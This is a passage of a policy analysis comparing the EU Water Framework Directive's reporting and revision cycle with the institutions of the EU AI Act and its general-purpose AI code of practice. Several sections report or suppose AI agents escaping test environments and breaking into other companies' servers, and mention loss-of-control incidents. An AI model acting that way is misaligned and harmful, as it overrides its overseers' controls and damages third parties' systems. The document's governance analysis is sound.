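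Under this rule, if the authorities measure ten elements instead of five, with the same error rate, a healthy river's chance of failing rises from 41% to 65%, although nothing in the water has changed. A river can also improve greatly in four elements without changing class if the fifth remains bad. A designer who adopted the rule as an alarm would be wise to publish the separate scores as well, so that people could see whether their efforts were working.

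### What the reports found

The Commission found that 39.5% of surface water bodies were in good or high ecological status in the third round of plans, compared with 39.1% for the same countries in the second. Both figures include artificial and heavily modified waters, such as canals and some harbours, for which the equivalent goal is good "ecological potential". The assessment covered about 97,000 surface water bodies in 20 member states. The other seven states (Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece, Ireland, Malta, Portugal and Slovenia) had not submitted their river basin plans by the cut-off date.

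The European Environment Agency (EEA) later published figures that point slightly the other way. It had electronic data from 25 member states, including the seven that the Commission had left out, but not from Finland and Hungary, whose results the Commission had taken from written plans. The two counts therefore have 18 countries in common.

| Count | Second plans | Third plans |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 20 member states | 39.1% | 39.5% |
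| EEA, 25 member states | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| EEA, all 27 member states | 42.4% | not available |
| EEA, 25 member states and Norway | not given | 47% |

About two thirds of the fall from the EEA's 42.4% to its 39.6% comes from leaving out Finland and Hungary, so the two figures don't show that Europe's waters got noticeably worse. Adding Norway raises the latest figure by more than seven points. The figures count water bodies, so a country that reports very many can change the average a lot. The 37% in Water News Europe's *Revision Water Framework Directive* seems to come from an earlier EEA count with 19 member states. On a like-for-like basis, the Commission's figure rose by 0.4 points and the EEA's fell by 0.9. Countries measure differently, so neither change is large enough to mean much. About 40% of the EU's surface waters were in good ecological condition, and six years of plans had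 not visibly changed that share.

Chemical status, which the directive assesses separately, looks worse. The Commission reports that the share of surface waters in good chemical status fell from 33.5% in 2015 to 26.8% in 2021. But more than two decades after the directive came into force, the chemical status of most surface waters was still unknown in Lithuania (94.6%), Denmark (92.5%) and Estonia (82.7%). Lithuania also had by far the largest reported fall in good chemical status, at 98.7%. With so many of its waters unclassified, this fall must largely reflect a move from "good" to "unknown", and is little evidence that the water became more polluted. Groundwater improved, with the share in good chemical status rising from 82.2% to 86% and the share with enough water from 92.4% to 95%.

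### Why the total barely moved

The Commission offers several explanations for the lack of progress in ecological status. One is that countries now find damage that was already there, because they monitor more places and more elements than before and some standards are stricter. The Commission thinks this may largely account for steep falls in the share of waters in good ecological condition in Poland (22.9%), Lithuania (15.5%), Slovakia (14.9%) and Czechia (13.3%). Algae, plants and invertebrates also show signs of improvement in lakes, as do invertebrates in rivers, but the "one out, all out" rule keeps most of this out of the headline figure.

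A proper test of this explanation would compare the same water bodies in both rounds, using the same elements and thresholds. The published totals do not allow that, partly because some countries redrew the boundaries of their water bodies between rounds. The chemical results allow a rougher check. A few persistent pollutants, such as mercury and some flame retardants, are now found almost everywhere, and countries have become better at detecting them. Without these substances, 81% of surface waters would be in good chemical status, roughly the same as in the previous round. The apparent chemical deterioration therefore comes mostly from pollutants whose measurement changed, which supports the monitoring explanation. However, the 81% figure does not show that other pollution is being brought under control, because it has hardly changed since the previous round.

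Better monitoring also cannot explain everything. The Commission found that countries very often relied on expert judgement or extrapolated from similar waters instead of measuring. Even if newly discovered damage has hidden real progress, about 60% of surface waters were still below the standard in 2021, six years after the original deadline.

A second possibility is that the pressures on water grew and cancelled out the benefits of the measures. The evidence for this is weaker. Climate change is raising water temperatures, and groundwater's share of all water extracted rose from 19% in 2000 to 23% in 2019. But the Commission describes considerable improvement in farm pollution since the 1990s followed by stagnation, which suggests that this pressure is more likely to have levelled off than to be rising. Some of the pressures are also old. Dams, drainage and straightened channels affect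 57% of surface water bodies, and rivers will not recover from dams that remain in place. Another 13% are affected by human pressures that the authorities have not identified, so an increase there could have gone unnoticed.

The best-supported explanation is that governments did not carry out enough of their plans. According to the Commission, they left a considerable number of the measures in the second plans undone. The most common obstacle was a lack of money (86%), followed by unexpected delays (81%) and missing national rules or similar mechanisms (70%). Governments probably underreport their own reluctance to confront farmers, since a shortage of funds is easier to admit. But the third plans themselves show a related weakness. They often left out the costs and financing of the measures, and contained no clear assessment of how far the waters were from good status. Without that assessment,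 a government cannot tell whether a measure would be enough even if fully carried out.

The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each cause contributed to the stagnation, but their order of importance seems fairly clear: monitoring explains much of the apparent decline in particular countries, and weak action explains why so little improvement offset it.

### From detection to correction

The Commission had already noticed the missing assessments. In the previous round, it recommended that countries calculate how far they would have to reduce nutrients and pesticides to reach good status, but few had done so by the next round. Countries had reported their plans, and the Commission had compared them and found a common fault, so the reporting loop worked up to the point where the local units, in this case national governments, had to act.

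The directive's legal sanctions did not prevent this. The Commission can easily show that a plan is late, and it challenged every late country. Proving that a government has done too little for a river is much harder when the river may need years to recover, the pollution comes from thousands of farms, and the directive allows exemptions. Such a regime can end up enforcing reporting requirements more strictly than requirements to improve conditions.

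Many of the remedies are also outside the control of the people who write the plans. In 2019, the Commission completed a fitness check, a formal evaluation of the directive and related water laws. According to the Council of the European Union, the evaluation found the legislation largely fit for purpose. The Commission says it also found that progress was slow because of factors such as late identification of pressures, lack of funding, and poor coordination with agriculture, energy and transport policy. A water authority can report that fertiliser is polluting a lake, but it does not set farm subsidies. An AI regulator could be in the same position if it found that employers were removing people from decisions because tax and labour law made that profitable.

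In 2020 the Commission decided to leave the directive itself unchanged, but the fitness check did lead it to propose revised pollutant lists in 2022. In October 2025 the Parliament's environment committee endorsed a compromise text that gives countries until 2039 to meet the new standards. The lists were revised in response to evidence, but full compliance is not due until 20 years after the evaluation. Like intercalibration, the guidance and the wider monitoring, the revision mostly improves how damage is detected. The participants have had much less success in changing the farming, building and industrial practices that cause it.

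### The dispute over revising the directive

When the Commission presented its Water Resilience Strategy in 2025, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, said that there would be no new legislation and that the EU needed to focus on implementing its existing laws, Water News Europe reports. But in December 2025 the Commission announced, in its RESourceEU Action Plan on the supply of critical raw materials, that it would revise the directive by the second quarter of 2026. The aim, as quoted in a complaint published by the European Environmental Bureau (EEB, 2026), was to simplify the law and remove "potential bottlenecks", making raw materials easier to obtain while still protecting the environment and human health. The Commission also promised guidance on permits, with a particular focus on mining.

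The European Commission then held a four-week call for evidence, starting on 17 March (Agence Europe, *European Commission launches call for evidence on targeted revision*, 2026). In the call, the Commission defended coordinated action across the EU, arguing that a failure to act upstream can undo the work of countries downstream. Some water organisations welcomed a limited revision. Water Europe (2026), which represents the water sector, wanted better permitting and digital governance but warned that simplification must not become deregulation.

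On 8 September 2026, five environmental groups complained to the European Ombudsman, the EU's independent watchdog. In Wetlands International Europe's *Our complaint to the Ombudswoman* (2026), they argue that the Commission committed to revising the directive before consulting properly and without publishing evidence that the directive was obstructing mines. They also note that it had passed its fitness check only a few years earlier. Reuters' *EU faces complaint over plan to simplify more environmental laws* (2026) reports that mining and metals companies say the law's safeguards delay their permits, and that the Commission says its dialogue with governments and stakeholders has been transparent and inclusive. The Ombudsman can investigate and make recommendations but cannot enforce them.

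The Commission's present intentions are unclear. Three days after the complaint, Euractiv's *Von der Leyen songe à une nouvelle législation européenne sur l'eau* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was considering a broader water law after a severe summer drought, and that the targeted revision would be dropped. Officials would neither confirm nor deny this. The Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) then announced a "European Water Initiative" to improve risk management, without mentioning the directive. Elena Hofmann's *Vereinfachen statt gestalten* lists the initiative among the Commission's plans for 2027 and welcomes it. But the *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) also promises further measures to speed up permits, so the pressure behind the original revision remains.

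An experimentalist should not object to the revision simply because companies asked for it. A mine operator who finds that a rule blocks useful projects for no environmental gain has learned something regulators should know. The problem is that the companies' request reached the Commission by a different route from the reports on water. Twenty years of monitoring and peer review pointed to missing money, unfinished measures and farm policy, whereas the proposed revision addressed mining permits. The directive's institutions could have tested the companies' claim by comparing how long permits take in different countries under the same EU law. If some countries issue permits quickly without harming their rivers, the others may need to copy their procedures, and the law could stay as it is.

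## Checking the EU AI Act's institutions against the model

The water directive has been running long enough to produce results, and they have been disappointing. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems have no results yet because the main duties do not yet apply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, deployers (organisations that use an AI system) must comply from 2 December 2027 if they use AI in listed fields such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 if they use it in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. For now, the five questions can test only the Act's design and the early habits of the bodies that will run it.

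The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. General-purpose AI models have separate rules.

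### Laboratory or product safety law?

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum argues that the Act is experimentalist, starting from the point that it contains few concrete rules apart from the bans, a register of AI systems and some duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Providers of high-risk systems manage their own risks and largely certify their own compliance. They keep considerable freedom as long as they document and justify their choices. Standards organisations will write much of the technical detail. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, but Crum expects them only after a long exchange in which the company can respond and fix the problem.

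Crum also notices that the Act contains two strategies. National authorities supervise most high-risk uses, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and one strategy may eventually dominate the other. He takes all this as a sign that the Act will work more as a laboratory for collective learning than as a basis for heavy-handed intervention.

The same law can also be read as product safety law, the kind that governs toys and lifts. Crum cites the legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, who observe that the Act treats risk narrowly. Like older product rules, it mainly addresses malfunction, with some attention to misuse. A system counts as high-risk because it belongs to a field on a fixed list, whether or not it has caused harm. Crum also cites Almada and Petit on the centralised supervision of general-purpose models. In Crum's summary, Almada and Anca Radu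 go further and argue that the product safety template undermines the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights.

Product safety regimes collect reports of failures, but they usually respond by having the product repaired or taken off the market. An experimentalist regime would also check whether the failure revealed a fault in the rule.

Crum's evidence that the Act leaves details open is stronger than his evidence that its institutions learn. A legislature can leave details for a committee to fill in without the committee hearing from the people affected. Using two strategies side by side is an experiment only if someone compares the results, and Crum grants that lawmakers may not have combined them on purpose. He is also writing mainly about relations between jurisdictions, and the EU could borrow an idea from Canada without learning anything from a hospital in Lyon. Finding out whether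 the Act has its own reporting loop requires tracing who reports to whom.

### Who does what, and what they hear

Six kinds of body matter here.

- National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules. They receive incident reports from providers, warnings from deployers, and the results of some deployers' assessments of the effect on fundamental rights.
- The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models and supervises certain AI systems directly. It also receives yearly reports on national test programmes.
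- The AI Board has one representative from each member state. According to the European Commission's *Article 65* page, the AI Office attends without a vote but provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. A standing sub-group gives market surveillance authorities a place to exchange information.
- The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts, appointed in June 2026, who advise on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that they contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. An incident with hiring software would not normally reach them.
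- The Advisory Forum represents companies and civil society, with a co-chair for each side. At its meeting on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members heard about the AI Office's enforcement work and discussed either AI companions or AI agents, two topics on which the Office might want advice.
- CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write technical standards that providers can follow to show that a high-risk system complies. The Act's article on incident reporting does not list them among the recipients, so they would have to hear of a failure from the Commission or from companies on their committees.

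The EU's legislature set the goal these bodies serve. Article 1 commits the EU to promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and supporting innovation, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. That goal is about as broad as "good water status", but the Act has no measure like the ecological quality ratio, so nobody could say whether Europe was 40% or 60% of the way to meeting it. The goal also leaves out much of what human influence involves. Crum points out that the Act does not address AI's possible effect on workers and jobs.

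Local units have a good deal of freedom in how they pursue the Act's goals. Providers choose how to manage risk, and governments decide how to staff their authorities. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight, but they can decide how to organise their staff to do it. One employer might have a recruiter check every rejection, and another a manager check a sample each month. Someone would then have to find out which method caught more mistakes.

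### From a rejected applicant to Brussels

Suppose a retailer uses software to sort CVs, and a recruiter discovers that it rejects nearly everyone who took a career break, most of them mothers. The definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 66 Tasks of the Board*, includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which would cover unlawful sex discrimination in hiring.

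The European Commission's *Article 26*, *Article 72* and *Article 73* pages set out what should happen next.

1. The retailer immediately tells the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.
2. The provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, as soon as it has established that the software caused the problem or probably did. It has at most 15 days from when it or the retailer became aware. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
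3. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It may not alter the software in a way that could spoil later study of the causes until it has told the authorities.
4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and informs the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.
5. The authority immediately notifies the Commission, whether or not it has acted.

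If everyone used all the time allowed, the authority would act 22 days after the retailer learned of the problem, which is very fast by the standards of the water directive.

The speed applies to the correction of one product. For the incident to change a rule, somebody in Brussels would have to connect it with other incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as partly an early warning system for harmful patterns. If similar reports came in about rival hiring tools in six countries, the Commission could revise its guidance or ask the standards organisations for a stricter test. Article 7 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list. According to *Article 66 Tasks of the Board*, the AI Board may give opinions on the evaluation and review of the Act, including on the serious incident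 reports.

All these steps are optional. Article 73 ends with the notification to the Commission and does not require anyone to analyse the notifications together, publish what they show, or explain a decision to leave a rule unchanged. An employer using a rival product might therefore never hear what the retailer discovered.

Some incidents will also drop out earlier, because the retailer has to notice the pattern and then decide that it is serious enough to report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) casts doubt on whether everyone will assess the threshold in the same way. If they don't, a country with many reports may simply have more careful employers, and the Commission could draw the wrong conclusion from comparing countries.

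### When nothing goes wrong

The most detailed information about ordinary use stops at an even lower level, with the provider. Article 72 requires each provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, including interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The provider uses this data to check that the system still complies. It has to put its monitoring plan in the technical documentation, but Article 72 does not require it to send the findings to an authority. The Commission must supply guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deployers have to comply. If someone collected the findings, a common template might make them easier to compare.

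Human influence can decline without triggering an incident report. Suppose the retailer's software works well and discriminates against nobody. In the first year, recruiters overrule it in one case out of ten. By the fifth, they overrule it in one out of 500, and the company has stopped training them to interview. The software may have become more accurate, or the recruiters may have stopped paying attention. Either way, there has been no serious incident to report to the authority. The system's logs could have shown the trend, but deployers only have to keep them for six months unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. A regulator who investigated in the fifth year might find no logs from the first four.

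The Act contains a model for closing this gap. Deployers who use AI to identify people from recorded images, such as police forces searching camera footage for a suspect, must report their use each year to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. The duty applies whether or not anything has gone wrong. Large employers could file a similar yearly report giving the number of decisions and how often a person changed the outcome. An authority would learn much more about human influence from this than from a file of incidents. Employers would object to the cost, with some reason, but their logs would already contain much of the data.

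Workers may provide another route, because employers must tell staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. A union that knows about the software can ask how the company is using it, but the Act leaves any further action to the union.

### A hospital's incident takes another route

Suppose a hospital's scan-reading software misses tumours and a patient dies. If the software is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to report the incident only when it breaches fundamental rights. The death itself falls under the separate reporting system for medical devices. The hospital would still have to tell the provider.

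One sensible reason for the exception is that reporting the same death twice, on two forms with two deadlines, would take time a company needs for the investigation. Taylor Wessing describes duplicate reporting as one of the biggest concerns for businesses and notes that the draft guidance gives similar relief in financial services and critical infrastructure, where other laws already require equivalent reports.

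But the exceptions cover some of the fields where AI failures could do the most damage. Someone who counted only the reports under the AI Act might conclude that hiring software is more dangerous than software for reading scans. If one authority supervises both laws, it can connect the two sets of reports. Otherwise, officials would have to arrange to share them. The water authorities had a similar problem with farm policy.

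### Assessing rights before use

Incident reports are filed after harm has occurred, but Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk system. As adopted in 2024, the article applies mainly to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who may be affected and how, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

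The duty covers only AI used in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, not AI that is high-risk because it forms part of a regulated product. A public hospital would therefore have to assess software that ranked its job applicants, but not a scan reader that was high-risk only as a medical device. A private retailer using the same hiring software would normally be exempt.

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire to serve as the template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Office developed it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. From 2 December 2027, deployers will have to use the final version and notify the market surveillance authority of the results, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. They must update the information if something changes.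 The Commission also plans an online tool for completing the questionnaire.

The AI Office is writing the template in a fairly experimentalist way. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Office invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, aiming to select a balanced mix of countries, uses and sizes of organisation. The pilot river basins tested water guidance in much the same way. If the trial shows that hospitals and small towns interpret a question differently, the Office can rewrite it before anyone depends on the answers.

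How much anyone learns from the template will depend on what authorities do with the answers. The answers are forecasts, and a town that wants to use benefits software will probably be optimistic about its fairness. Because the questions are standard, an authority could compare 50 towns' forecasts with each other, and then with the complaints each town received two years later. The announcement describes no such comparison. Without one, deployers may come to treat the questionnaire as a form to complete before installation, and an online tool that makes it easy to fill in could encourage that.

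### Sandboxes as local experiments

The regulatory sandbox sounds like the most experimental part of the Act. Companies can volunteer to develop and test innovative AI systems in a sandbox for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. Studies suggest that financial sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment. This is good evidence that they helped companies, but little evidence about whether regulators went on to write better rules.

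Every member state must set up a sandbox or join one. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that legislators have postponed it by a year. They have also allowed the AI Office to run its own sandbox for systems it supervises.

According to Marcelin's summary of Deirdre Ahern's August 2025 count, only Spain had a sandbox running. Five other countries were setting theirs up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not communicated any plans. These figures cover 26 of the 27 member states, and more sandboxes may have opened since.

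One of the two kinds of report a sandbox produces is the exit report. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that it records what a company did in the sandbox and the results. Under the rules reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the Commission and the AI Board can read the report only if the company agrees, and it can be published only if both the company and the national authority agree. This protects trade secrets and probably makes companies more willing to join. But it also lets a company whose test went badly withhold the most instructive kind of report from the Commission, the Board and the public.

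The national authority must also report on its sandbox to the AI Office and the Board every year, starting one year after the sandbox opens, according to activeMind.legal. Blue Note Logic adds that the authority must publish the report or an abstract online. As adopted in 2024, Article 57(16) requires these reports to include lessons learnt and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act. On paper, this is the closest the Act comes to a complete reporting loop, since a local body must regularly send findings to people who can propose changes to the rules. However, the findings will mostly concern new products and companies that volunteered. A six-month sandbox test of hiring software, for example, cannot show how relying on it for ten years affects recruiters.

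Spain's experience suggests that lessons from a sandbox do reach people outside it. The Spanish sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and Marcelin reports that the experience enabled AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, to publish compliance guidelines that December. Digdir, Norway's digitalisation agency, describes Spain as an active member of the Board's sub-group on sandboxes, where it shared its progress. So far, this has helped companies follow the existing rules. The evidence of experimentalism would be stronger if the Spanish tests had also led to a change in those rules.

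The main doubts are about capacity. Some national authorities will have more money and staff than others, and Marcelin warns that companies might choose the least demanding sandbox. When Marcelin wrote in April 2026, the Commission had published draft rules for running sandboxes but not adopted them, so governments were designing schemes and training staff on their own. Uniform rules would make it harder for companies to seek out the easiest sandbox, but would also remove some of the differences that regulators could learn from. A compromise would be to allow the differences but require an authority that approved every system it tested to explain its methods to one that had rejected several.

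### The Board's tenth meeting

The AI Board is the obvious place for that kind of questioning. It met ten times between September 2024 and November 2026, according to the European Commission's list. National experience has been on the agenda from early on. Malta, Finland and Slovenia described their approaches to AI governance in December 2024 (European Commission, *Second meeting of the AI Board*, 2024), and the next meeting began with a roundtable on the subject.

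At the AI Board's tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, member states presented their work on AI literacy, sandboxes, the appointment of market surveillance authorities and the bans on certain practices. Participants also reviewed AI's capabilities and recent incidents, and heard from the EU's envoy for industrial AI. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not mention comparing countries on a common measure, asking any country to explain a poor result, or making recommendations that a government would have to answer at the next meeting.

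This exchange of experience falls short of peer review because a government that chooses its own topic and evidence can present its best programme and leave out an office that has no staff. Intercalibration forced countries with lax water standards to tighten them, but the Board's members seem to have faced no comparable pressure.

That judgement may be too harsh, because a short news item would not record a sharp exchange between officials, and more searching comparisons may take place in the sub-groups. There is also little to compare until the high-risk rules apply, so a fair test will come after December 2027. The Board could then ask each country how many incident reports it had received per thousand registered high-risk systems, and why a country with many systems had received hardly any.

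At the meeting, the Board did endorse new rules of procedure that could help, under which it will elect a chair for two years. Ireland chaired the November meeting as holder of the EU Council's presidency, which rotates every six months. A two-year chair would have time to agree on a measure, collect the figures and bring the results back to the same people.

### Scoring the five elements

The scores below apply only to the high-risk rules as they stood in early December 2026. "Partial" means that the Act provides a route but leaves out an important group or makes a necessary step optional. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, but they did so before deployers had any duty to report incidents, so revision is scored "partial".

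| Element | Score | Article or practice relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional goal, set jointly | Partial | Article 1 sets a broad goal without a measure of progress; Article 66 lets the Board advise on reviewing the Act |
| Local discretion | Present | Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise oversight; providers largely assess themselves; governments design their own sandboxes under Article 57 |
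| Regular reports on results | Partial | Article 73 covers serious incidents and Article 57(16) covers sandboxes; Article 72 leaves data on ordinary use with the provider |
| Peer review | Absent | Governments present their experience at the AI Board, with no common measure or follow-up in the published accounts |
| Revision in response to reports | Partial | Articles 57(16) and 66 allow reports to inform changes; Article 73 requires no analysis or reply after the Commission is notified |

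## Checking the code of practice for general-purpose AI

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, offer more evidence because they already apply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules are short, and a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies most of the detail.

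The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose AI models. The third chapter, on safety and security, covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly those at or near the frontier of capability. The drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its rules.

### Who wrote it and who signed

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them spent nine months on the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in the wider process, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts published three drafts before the final version, which came out more than two months after the Act's deadline.

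By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. In February 2026 the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories, so some companies may have left since.

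Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they must show by other means that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

### Article 56, clause by clause

Article 56 of the Act governs these codes. The version adopted in 2024 includes most steps of an experimentalist cycle, though many of its clauses set out only what officials "shall aim to" do.

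- **Paragraphs 1 to 3** make the AI Office responsible for getting codes written. It may invite developers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, academics and other companies may support the work. A code should cover which systemic risks exist and how developers should assess and manage them.
- **Paragraph 4** calls for clear objectives, with key performance indicators "as appropriate", and for attention to the interests of people affected. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. Its drafters sharpened the reporting duties instead.
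- **Paragraph 5** calls for regular reports to the AI Office on what signatories have done and what came of it, measured against the indicators where there are any.
- **Paragraph 6** has the AI Office and the AI Board monitor whether signatories are achieving the code's objectives, and publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The Commission and the Board have confirmed that it is.
- **Paragraph 7** lets the AI Office invite every developer to join. Those without systemic-risk models can limit themselves to the basic duties.
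- **Paragraph 8** has the AI Office encourage and facilitate review and adaptation of the code, particularly as technical standards emerge.
- **Paragraph 9** lets the Commission impose common rules if nobody could finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate.

The lack of indicators weakens paragraphs 5 and 6 as well. Two developers can each send the AI Office a long and honest report, but the Office cannot compare the reports if the developers tested different things and used different units. The drafters had a reasonable excuse, because methods for testing these models were changing quickly and an indicator chosen in 2025 might have been useless a year later. But the water authorities also had to start with imperfect measures, which they could then improve through intercalibration.

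### Is the fallback a penalty default?

Paragraph 9 looks like a penalty default. It probably put some pressure on the drafting, since the final code appeared about three weeks before the August deadline. But developers probably had little reason to fear it. By the third draft, the Commission had most of a workable rulebook and could have turned it into common rules. In Sabel and Zeitlin's terms, that is closer to the shadow of hierarchy than to a penalty default.

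The threat also does not cover the failures that matter here, such as a developer staying out of a good code or filing poor reports under it. The Commission can carry it out only if the code is missing or inadequate, so Meta's refusal did not trigger it. Now that the Commission and the Board have found the code adequate, the AI Office would have to reverse that judgement before the Commission could use the power.

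The pressure on individual developers comes from the Commission's enforcement powers, which began in August 2026. At a press briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. Losing the European market would be severe enough to make any developer cooperate, but the Commission may hesitate to go that far once European companies and governments rely on a model. Developers who don't sign the code also face more paperwork and more questions, which is a credible threat but a weak incentive to sign.

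### One developer's reports

The safety chapter is much more specific than Article 56 about reporting. Suppose a signatory plans to release its most capable model at the start of March.

1. By mid-February it must have approved its safety and security framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk. The framework describes the levels of risk the company recognises, the safeguards each level requires, and when the company expects a model to exceed the highest level it has reached so far. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
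2. Before release, the company identifies and analyses the model's systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.
3. By release day it gives the AI Office a model report, which justifies the decision to release. The report also lists conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, so the company has to say in advance what would prove it wrong. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith and has received an interim version.
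4. In May, one of the model's agents breaks out of a test and into another company's servers. The developer has five days from learning of the model's involvement to send an initial report. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the causes is due within 60 days after it has resolved the incident.
5. The break-in may undermine the reasons for thinking the model safe. If so, the developer updates its model report within a reasonable time, and may have to reassess its framework too. Each update comes with a changelog explaining what changed and why. Without an incident, the model report would normally need updating every six months and the framework would need reassessing every year.

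The incident report has a space for the developer to recommend actions to the AI Office. In principle, a company could use it to say that one of the code's own measures had failed. Samwald and colleagues also state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which partly addresses the problem of the governments that kept quiet about workplace safety.

| Document | AI Office | National authorities | Public and other developers |
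|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full copy | No general duty to send it | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | Full copy, apart from national security redactions | No general duty to send it | Summary, on the same condition |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, then updates | Where applicable | No duty to publish |
| Detailed test records | On request | No general duty to send them | No duty to publish |

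The AI Office is therefore the only body that routinely sees all the documents. A developer is supposed to reconsider its own model report when a serious incident or near miss involves a similar model, including a competitor's, but it may never hear of the incident unless the competitor or the AI Office tells it, or the press finds out. The code requires developers to take account of relevant information the AI Office passes on, but it does not specify when the Office must pass information on.

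### Comparison among signatories

The code contains one mechanism that could work like peer review. Frameworks have to be at least "state of the art", which the drafters define as going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that developers of these models currently accept as the best. If one company finds a better way to stop agents escaping from tests, the others may eventually have to match it. A company can also use an unlisted method if it keeps a justification for the AI Office, and the drafters say that a method with equal or better results should be considered for wider adoption. This resembles the announced departures from a rule that Sabel and Simon describe. But someone has to decide whether the new method is better, and the code doesn't assign that task to anyone.

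The Signatory Taskforce is the natural place to check the code of practice. The AI Office set it up in February 2026 and chairs it, and most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The taskforce must meet at least once a year. Its members exchange views on applying the code and can contribute to guidance.

The Signatory Taskforce had already met four times by 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports a discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a developer to push ahead with more capable models because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The clauses are a good subject for comparison because each company's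 exception depends on what the others do, and several companies with the same exception could end up racing one another. The Office evidently raised the clauses with the whole group, but CADE's account does not mention any company having to defend its own clause to the others, and competitors have good reasons to be polite about each other's clauses in a shared meeting.

### The first requests

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission an early chance to use its powers. One of OpenAI's agents escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Euronext, officials told reporters that both developers had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

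The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. That is more than the number of signatories on the September list, so the Office was probably also questioning companies that had not signed the code. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

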